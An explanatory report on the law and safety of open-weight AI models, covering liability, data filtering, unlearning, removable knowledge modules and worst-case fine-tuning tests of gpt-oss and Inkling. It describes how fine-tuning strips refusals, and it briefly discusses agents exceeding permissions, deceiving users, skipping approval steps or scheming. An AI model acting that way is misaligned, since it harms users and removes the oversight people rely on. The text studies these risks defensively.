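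Cards also tend to leave out the earlier models used in a model's training. Developers may train a model on another model's answers, or use another model to score its answers during training. The new model can inherit the earlier model's behaviors and faults. If the card doesn't mention the earlier model, the clinic can't know that a fault someone found in that model might also affect its own. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that prioritizes this history over benchmark scores.

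The number of times a model was downloaded explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related keywords its card contained, even though more people rely on popular models. The developer's identity mattered much more, and Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team. Keywords are a crude measure, but the result gives little reason to hope that demand from users will improve the cards.

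Use policies may also be hard to enforce. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify them. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that people never accepted and may not have seen. Chae and colleagues propose writing the use policy into the licence and having hosting sites ask people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading. That would help an honest clinic learn which uses the developer considers unsafe, but it wouldn't stop someone planning an attack.

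The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to forbid particular uses in its licence for safety reasons and keep the AI Act's open-source exemption, provided the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. But the exemption frees developers from the duty to inform companies that build on their models, even though adapters and deployers of open models have to do more of the safety work themselves.

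### When an adapter becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. If that company uploads the model to a hosting site, the company is still the provider and the site is not. An adapter becomes the provider of its own version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the adapter uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the adapter can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for a model without it.

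Very few adapters come close to the threshold. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so an adapter would have to use more than 10^25 to cross it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens of medical notes would therefore take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

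The Commission chose a high threshold because it expects a modification that large to change the model's risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. But computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, since removing a model's refusals takes very little of it. The general test might still cover such a removal, because it could significantly change the systemic risk. However, the guidelines give adapters little reason to expect this, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

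An adapter that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the adapter must also notify the Commission, evaluate its version of the model and reduce that version's risks.

A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the European market, a customer that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility follows control, because the customer must answer for a model it did not train and may know little about.

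### Negligence and the Hand formula

An adapter with no duties under the AI Act can still be sued for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and so causing foreseeable harm. The EU has no common rule for such claims about AI, so each country's law applies. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

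The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, has published a statement on how existing English law deals with harm from AI. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that, under the statement, developers could be liable if they have created a "source of danger". According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the panel expects companies to keep dividing AI risks among themselves mainly by contract. Those contracts settle little for a patient, who normally has no contract with the model's developer.

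A court may relieve a company of liability when a criminal deliberately misuses its product, but it may decide otherwise if the danger of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuses, including help with biological and cyber weapons. A developer that has listed a misuse would struggle to argue later that it was unforeseeable.

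A developer that foresees a harm still has to work out how much it should spend to prevent it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard to look after it. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, the burden of a precaution should be compared with the amount of expected harm it prevents.

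Suppose a model has a 2% chance, over its lifetime, of helping someone do $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests for $2 million, which lowers the chance to 0.5% as long as the refusals stay in place. It can also filter dangerous material out of the training data for $6 million, including the value that legitimate users lose, which halves whatever chance remains. Suppose also that misusers can undo the refusals but not the filtering. These numbers are invented, and real safeguards may not last that well.

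For a hosted model, the developer owes refusal training because it prevents $15 million of expected harm and costs $2 million. Filtering the data as well would lower the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.25%, but the developer doesn't owe this because it would cost $6 million and prevent only another $2.5 million of expected harm.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights, and misusers can then remove the refusals, which destroys 95% of the benefit of refusal training. The training then prevents only $750,000 of harm from misuse, less than it costs. Filtering lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 1% and prevents $10 million of harm, so the developer owes filtering instead.

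| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented on a hosted model | Owed? | Harm prevented with published weights | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which misusers can undo | $2 million | $15 million | Yes | $0.75 million | No |
| Filtering the training data, which they cannot undo | $6 million | $2.5 million beyond refusal training | No | $10 million | Yes |

In this example, a developer that gives up control of its model has to spend more on safety than one that keeps control. Refusal training might still be worthwhile on the open model for other reasons. For instance, the developer would owe it if it prevented $3 million of harm to ordinary users from bad medical advice.

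The formula also applies to the choice between hosting and publishing. The hosted model costs $2 million to protect and leaves $5 million of expected harm, a total of $7 million. The open model costs $6 million to protect and leaves $10 million of expected harm, a total of $16 million. Publishing the weights is therefore justified only if it brings people at least $9 million more in benefits than hosted access would. For a widely used model, the competition and research that defenders of open weights describe could easily be worth that much.

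These results depend heavily on the 2% chance. With published weights, the developer owes the filtering only if the original chance is above 1.2%, and no judge could reliably tell 1% from 2%. The filtering would also no longer be worth its cost if another company published an equally capable model without it and half the misusers switched to that model, because it would then prevent only $5 million of harm.

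### Product liability from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets an injured patient claim compensation without proving that somebody was careless, as a negligence suit would require. The patient has to show only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software, whether downloaded or used online. Companies cannot claim under it, and people cannot claim for financial loss or discrimination alone. A patient injured by a wrong dose could therefore claim, but the clinic could not recover what it had spent on the software.

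The patient may be able to claim compensation from several companies. According to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, both the maker of a finished product and the maker of a component can be liable. An adapter can be too. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and puts it back on the market, legally becomes its manufacturer. Mondaq thinks a software update or reconfiguration may be enough if it contributes to a defect. The firm that fine-tuned the clinic's model could therefore have to compensate the patient even if it is far below the AI Act's threshold.

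A warning on a model card doesn't free a developer from this liability. Courts must judge a product by the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as mistakes by children or people who aren't concentrating. That could cover a tired doctor who approves a summary without reading it. It is much less likely to cover someone who removes a model's safeguards to build a weapon, because the Directive refers to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances".

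A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect appeared only after the sale. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that this defence no longer works if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The developer of a hosted model clearly has that control. A developer of open weights can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it, and courts have yet to decide whether that counts as control.

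The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a non-profit publishes a model and a company builds it into a product, only the company can be liable for the model's defects. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid service would probably struggle to use this exemption, because giving a product away can still be a commercial activity. The Directive also describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code, but most developers of open-weight models withhold their training code.

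These rules may reach courts slowly. By June, Hungary was the only member state to have adopted the necessary law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft. Britain may adopt similar rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes treating software and AI systems as products and clarifying who is liable after a substantial modification.

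### When nobody downstream can test, be found or pay

Dividing the duties works best when each party is competent, known to the others and able to pay for the harm it causes. But many clinics have nobody who can evaluate a model, and even a clinic that has an evaluator may be too small to notice a rare fault.

Suppose the model gets a dose wrong in one summary out of 10,000. A clinic that produces 2,000 summaries a year would see the error about once every five years, and would probably take it for an ordinary slip. Across 500 such clinics, it would happen about 100 times a year. A tester would need about 30,000 summaries, or 15 years of one clinic's work, to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

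Barrett and colleagues have a better rule for this case than Buytaert's. They advise an organisation to take on a safety task if it has enough information and ability to act usefully, or has substantially more than others in the chain. For a rare fault in the model itself, that organisation is usually the developer or an adapter with many customers. The clinic should still try the model on its own notes and have a doctor check the results. If it can't do even that, it shouldn't connect the model to patient records.

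An adapter may upload a model under a false name and disappear, so that nobody can find the person responsible. Legal 500 reports that under the new Directive distributors, and in some circumstances online platforms, can become liable if they fail to identify their supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month. This gives them a good reason to know whom they deal with. But Mondaq says the rule for platforms covers those where consumers make contracts with traders, and a site that offers free downloads may not be one.

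Even when everyone involved is known, a court may find nobody liable. APIL, which represents personal injury lawyers in Britain, worries that a court could treat what a system learns after release as a new event that breaks the link between the developer's choices and the injury. The victim would then get no compensation. The Directive partly addresses this in the EU, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

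The hardest case is an adapter that can't pay for the damage it causes. If a firm owns $1 million and its modification has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm to others is $20 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $20,000. It has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on a precaution, even one that would remove the whole risk.

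Compulsory insurance could help with ordinary injuries, since an insurer would want to know what the firm had tested before setting a price. It would help less with an attack that causes billions in damage, because few insurers would cover a firm of that size for so much. A large developer could pay more, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Being able to sue an adapter afterwards would help very little with harm on that scale, so the developer has to take precautions before it publishes the weights.

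## Whether alignment work lasts once the weights are public

Anyone who has a model's weights can quickly and cheaply remove its trained refusals. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that this is true of its own open-weight models and does not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard.

A duty to align an open model can cover more than refusals, which alone would do little to stop an attacker. A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, try to erase it later, or confine it to a part of the model that is deleted before release. Some of these measures last much longer than refusals. Even a safeguard that an attacker could remove may still protect everyone who leaves it in place, and most users of open models are not attackers.

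### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. Developers can filter this collection before training starts by removing documents on a dangerous subject. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of just getting it to output what it has already learned.

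O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology that is relevant to biological weapons. Their full filter works like this:

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the collection.
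3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scores each remaining document for dangerous content.
4. The program discards documents that score above a set threshold, and the developer trains a new model on the rest.

The classifier keeps harmless documents from being discarded just because they mention a pathogen. The whole filtering process takes less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For the main stage of training, however, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

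They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights this way, along with an unfiltered one for comparison. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version that never presented the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, but they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

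O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on texts about the missing subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

That is a big improvement on a very low starting point. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material may be the more serious obstacle. The documents and test questions used in this research cost over $200,000 to produce, and material useful to a weapon-maker would probably be harder to assemble. But only the first attacker would have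 to pay for it, because others could download the retrained model.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker with a search tool could therefore supply many of the missing facts, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could also read the papers without the model. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search a subject more effectively than beginners, so a model that lacks the background may still do worse on a complicated real task. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

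Filtering training data seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A model doesn't need such facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, the most durable safeguard limits what a model can do, whereas most alignment work shapes how it tends to behave.

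### Whether filtering works in other models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and weaker than other open models of their size. Several experiments in 2026 suggest that filtering works better as models grow, but all of them used even smaller models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Models can learn from such small fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases left in English pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth.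 The gap grew with the size of the model.

They also found that filtering didn't make a model harder to align. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which is reassuring after the disappointing results with toxic text.

A developer may be able to improve on filtering by also discouraging unwanted knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring a one-billion-weight model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one as they did after filtering alone.

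Filtering has also worked on models that predict proteins instead of words. Developers typically publish these models' weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the larger ones generally lost more ability on viral tasks. This is a real drawback in a scientific model, because a vaccine researcher may need the ability that the developer removed.

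Casper and colleagues report, however, that OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, a leading open model, and found it ineffective. They think the details of the filter may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough of them for anyone to compare. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) warns on theoretical grounds that even a perfect filter doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn the filtered subject.

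A very capable model might also work out what its developer left out of its training data. Thinking Machines Lab is hopeful about biology, where much of the important knowledge is particular protocols and experimental results that a model can't easily deduce, but it still calls this an open research question. The prospects look worse for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Filtering may therefore be least useful against cyber risks, which seem the most urgent because there is the most evidence for them today.

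### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to retrain the model from scratch to filter its training data. Unlearning takes less compute, because the developer only trains the finished model further so that it does badly on the unwanted subject but keeps its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training also tries to make later fine-tuning less effective. In some versions, the developer simulates attacks on the model during training and rewards it for withstanding them.

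Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. Other researchers usually get worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps when others attacked them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that attackers can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples.

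One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest using more varied attacks and starting during pretraining. They also acknowledge that training a finished model may never remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

Unlearning can still be useful alongside filtering, whose main weakness is that the model can use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, made the model much worse at using such facts. But none of their defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

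The researchers had less success teaching models false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added these versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

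With filtering, a developer that wants one version with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for the public has to train two models. In July 2026 the research company AE Studio and Anthropic published a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that produces both from a single training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

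GRAM adds a small block of weights to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on ordinary text updates the main weights as usual. Training on virology always updates the virology block but only sometimes updates the main weights, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the block. The developer can later delete the block, which removes most of the model's ability in that subject.

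Roland and colleagues tested this on a model of 800 million weights with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Since each block can be on or off, one training run produced 16 possible versions. Deleting a block worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data and had little effect on the model's other abilities. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger models lost more of the removed subject.

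GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes an earlier method of the same kind, identifies getting good labels as a critical difficulty for filtering, because nobody can check billions of documents by hand. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the filtered model still predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Even the 60% figure overstates how much the model knows about those subjects, because a small model's success at predicting any text depends largely on a general grasp of the language.

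The durability test was mild. The simulated attacker fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method whose effects mostly disappeared. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the missing ability. GRAM's inventors also ran these tests themselves, and unlearning methods have often looked stronger in their inventors' tests than in tests by others.

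In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions this research as a promising way to make open models safer. The developer would delete the sensitive blocks before publishing the weights. A developer that wants only one reduced version could get much the same result from filtering. GRAM offers a saving when the developer also wants to host the full model for trusted customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious, calling the results preliminary and saying that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate.

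### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern whether safeguards last, and others concern what a developer can do if they don't.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
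| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using harmful information that it looks up |
| Tests on altered models | How to standardise the tests; which alterations reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct parts of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers; how to make such split models cheap enough to use; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
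| Tracing models | How to make a model's watermark survive modification; how to trace a model's ancestry; how a developer can prove what it trained a model on |

If the law required developers to filter dangerous documents out of their training data, a developer could not yet prove to a regulator that it had done so without showing the regulator the data. Cryptographic proofs would solve this in principle, but for now they take far too much computing power for a large model.

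Developers say little about any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss report described testing what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards. A company may do such work without reporting it, but people who download the model have no way of knowing.

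Experts who have compared these methods generally favour filtering. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute name the choice of training data and audits by people with full access to the model as the two most important measures for open models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. These opinions fit the published comparisons, but they are not entirely independent. The institute helped carry out *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper, who led the paper's experiments on attacks and existing safeguards, was also a lead writer of the Consensus.

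A law could reasonably require a developer of a capable open model to consider filtering and to explain any decision against it, but not to prove that the effects of filtering are permanent. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only make safeguards harder to undo.

### Honest users and misusers

So far the test of a safeguard has been whether a hostile person can defeat it. That test is right for knowledge of biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, but wrong for most of the harm that alignment work prevents.

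A teenager might tell a homework app built on an open-weight model that she wants to hurt herself. Neither she nor the company behind the app has any reason to remove the training that makes the model respond with care, and she is not affected if someone else removes it from another copy. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab had an outside company test how they respond to vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety. Those results are evidence of how every unchanged copy responds.

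The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar point about content filters that developers publish alongside a model. Users can switch them off at once, but the institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, so protection against unsophisticated misuse may be weakening.

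A minority of honest users want fewer refusals for a particular purpose. Hugging Face's security team, for example, needed a model that would examine attack code. These users usually know what they have changed. The more common problem is an adapter that weakens a safeguard by accident.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken a model's alignment, especially when the person fine-tuning it chooses poor settings or trains for the wrong number of steps, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. The developer could help by publishing settings it has found to be safe. Another remedy, *DataShield* (2026), measures how far each training example would push the model towards complying with harmful requests, so that users can find the worst examples before training. A company that hosts fine-tuning could run this check for its customers,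 but people who download the weights would have to run it themselves.

Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models trained on filtered data on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on the weapons-related questions didn't change. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the effects of circuit breaking.

| Safeguard | Honest user of the unchanged model | Honest adapter who fine-tunes it | Determined misuser |
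|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and careful behaviour | Protects | May weaken unnoticed | Little obstacle |
| Separate content filters | Protect if the deployer installs them | Keep running, since they are separate | No obstacle |
| Unlearning, including circuit breaking | Protects against accidental exposure | Can wear off quickly | Small obstacle |
| Filtering the training data | Protects, but removes useful knowledge too | Lasted in the one test on harmless text | Larger obstacle, mainly through the cost of data |

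People who call it pointless to align an open model are considering only users who will deliberately remove its safeguards. A developer that cites the model's refusals as proof that its weights are safe to publish is ignoring those users. When assessing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, the developer should assume that the refusals will be gone. When assessing the risk to a teenager using an app, it should judge the model as she will encounter it, including after the kind of fine-tuning that an app company is likely to do. Whether the developer is legally liable for leaving out a removable safeguard may also depend on which of these risks is involved.

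### Whether a model's own restraint survives fine-tuning

Alignment work is also meant to stop a model from doing harm on its own initiative, such as by deceiving its users or getting around restrictions to finish a task. This harm can occur without misuse, when the person fine-tuning the model has an ordinary purpose and wants it to behave.

Research on harmless fine-tuning provides little direct evidence about whether it makes a model more willing to exceed its permissions. *DataShield* and the studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss measure whether a model answers harmful requests. Fine-tuning could make a model more willing to exceed its permissions without making it more willing to answer harmful requests, or the reverse.

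This restraint may be as shallow as refusals, since developers instil it largely through the same kind of late training. Filtering probably can't replace that training, because going beyond one's instructions is a tendency rather than a body of facts. Some ordinary fine-tuning might even reward the wrong thing. If a bank trains an agent on thousands of examples of completed transfers, and none shows the agent stopping to ask for approval, it may learn that only finishing the job matters.

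The bank, however, wants the safeguard to work. Unlike an attacker, who looks for ways to break it, the bank would gladly add training examples of the agent asking for approval and test the agent again afterwards. A safeguard that an attacker could break may be good enough for a user who wants to keep it and knows how to check it.

Even careful developers don't yet repeat alignment tests on fine-tuned versions of their models, or at least don't report doing so. Thinking Machines Lab had Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examine Inkling for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. The lab also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and measured their biological, chemical and cyber abilities. In its account, the lab doesn't mention running Apollo's tests on any fine-tuned version. Before release, a developer could fine-tune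 its model for a few typical jobs, such as customer service, coding and clinical notes, and repeat the tests on each version. It could then publish the tests with the weights so that a bank or a clinic can run them on its own version.

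## Whether a developer can know before release what others could do with the model

Developers can't make an open model's safeguards permanent, but before publishing the weights they can measure how dangerous the model is without those safeguards. In worst-case testing, a developer removes the safeguards from a private copy, measures its dangerous abilities and compares them with those of models already available. If the altered copy is little help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, it matters much less that others will remove the published model's safeguards.

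Tests of the published version can't show what others could do with the model, although OpenAI notes that developers of earlier open models estimated possible harms from how often the models refused unsafe requests.

### What OpenAI learned about gpt-oss

In its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI played an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. One altered version almost never refused a request and was about as capable as the original. OpenAI trained other versions further to make them as good as possible at biology or hacking. It did not test whether the model could help improve AI systems, the third danger its safety policy tracks, because it thought gpt-oss was far below a worrying level at this.

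OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a beginner meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

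The table shows how gpt-oss did in biology after the extra training.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
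| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why a procedure that isn't online went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests with SecureBio | Pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About the same on average | Roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, provided the main outside check. The research organisation METR and others commented on the work.

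The altered model beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the long written answers, but was much worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. A beginner in a laboratory would probably need both skills, so the result doesn't directly give the probability that someone could make a weapon. The model was also fairly close to reaching "High", and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

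In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In OpenAI's tests on five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, which training on hacking did not fix.

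According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The company decided that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open models but would not substantially advance it, and released the weights in August.

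The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss stood out from rival open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training, which would presumably have raised their scores. But OpenAI also built the model, ran most of the tests, set the danger level and made the decision. SecureBio could check part of the evidence, but it was OpenAI that judged a small increase acceptable.

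### What Thinking Machines Lab learned about Inkling

Before releasing its two Inkling models in 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had its own staff check whether the models had knowledge useful for weapons and hacking and could put it into practice. The staff also tested how the models handled ordinary misuse, and gave them harmful requests alongside similar but innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The results were in line with those of other open models.

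Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for loss of control. FAR.AI tested the versions that the lab had trained to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offered.

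The lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, since the models accept images and sound and are easy to customise. A model that provides no more knowledge than competing models could still be more dangerous if untrained people found it much easier to use.

Outside testers covered more dangers for Inkling than for gpt-oss, but the worst-case test seems to have been narrower. Thinking Machines Lab describes removing the refusals but does not mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI also shows how close gpt-oss came to o3 on each test, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's account of its decision gives no scores, so readers cannot check its conclusion that Inkling was "comparable" to other open models.

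### Marginal risk

Both companies relied mainly on marginal risk, which is the risk of some harm after the release minus what that risk would have been without it. NTIA applied this standard to open models in 2024, and Zhang takes the idea from a paper published that year by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public.

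The risk a release adds depends on the baseline chosen as R₀. For example, the yearly chance of a serious attack might be 1% if attackers have no AI models, 2% with the models already available and 2.1% after a new release. The release adds 0.1 percentage points compared with existing models, while all the models together, including the new one, add 1.1 points compared with a world without AI models. Zhang warns that developers often struggle to establish a shared baseline, which can make such comparisons misleading.

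A developer can also make its model look safer by comparing it with a stronger one. Including o3 in the baseline assumes that an attacker could get o3's full ability through a hosted service. Some could, but they would have to keep getting past its refusals, and OpenAI might notice and ban them. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own hardware has neither problem. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models therefore gives a better measure of what publishing the weights changes, and gpt-oss did add something to what those models could do.

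Neither company could measure R₁ or R₀ directly, so they compared test scores. But a model that scores 5% higher on a biology test does not make an attack 5% more likely. Extra ability might not affect the likelihood of an attack until a beginner can finish the last difficult step, and then might increase it a lot.

Marginal risk works as a standard for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can switch to whichever model is most useful. It is a poor standard for Apollo's tests. If Inkling went beyond its instructions as often as other open models do, a company that chose Inkling would still suffer the damage. Thinking Machines Lab reports its outside tests by comparison with existing open models, but someone deploying an agent needs to know how often it misbehaves in absolute terms.

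### When the baseline rises with every release

Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers release open models one after another, each 5% more capable in some dangerous respect than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the increases compound, so the tenth model is about 63% more capable than the original baseline. A single developer that proposed an increase that large would probably have to justify it.

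If experts had agreed at the start that a 50% increase would be too dangerous, the ninth release would pass that limit, even though its developer would have added no more, in proportion, than the first developer did.

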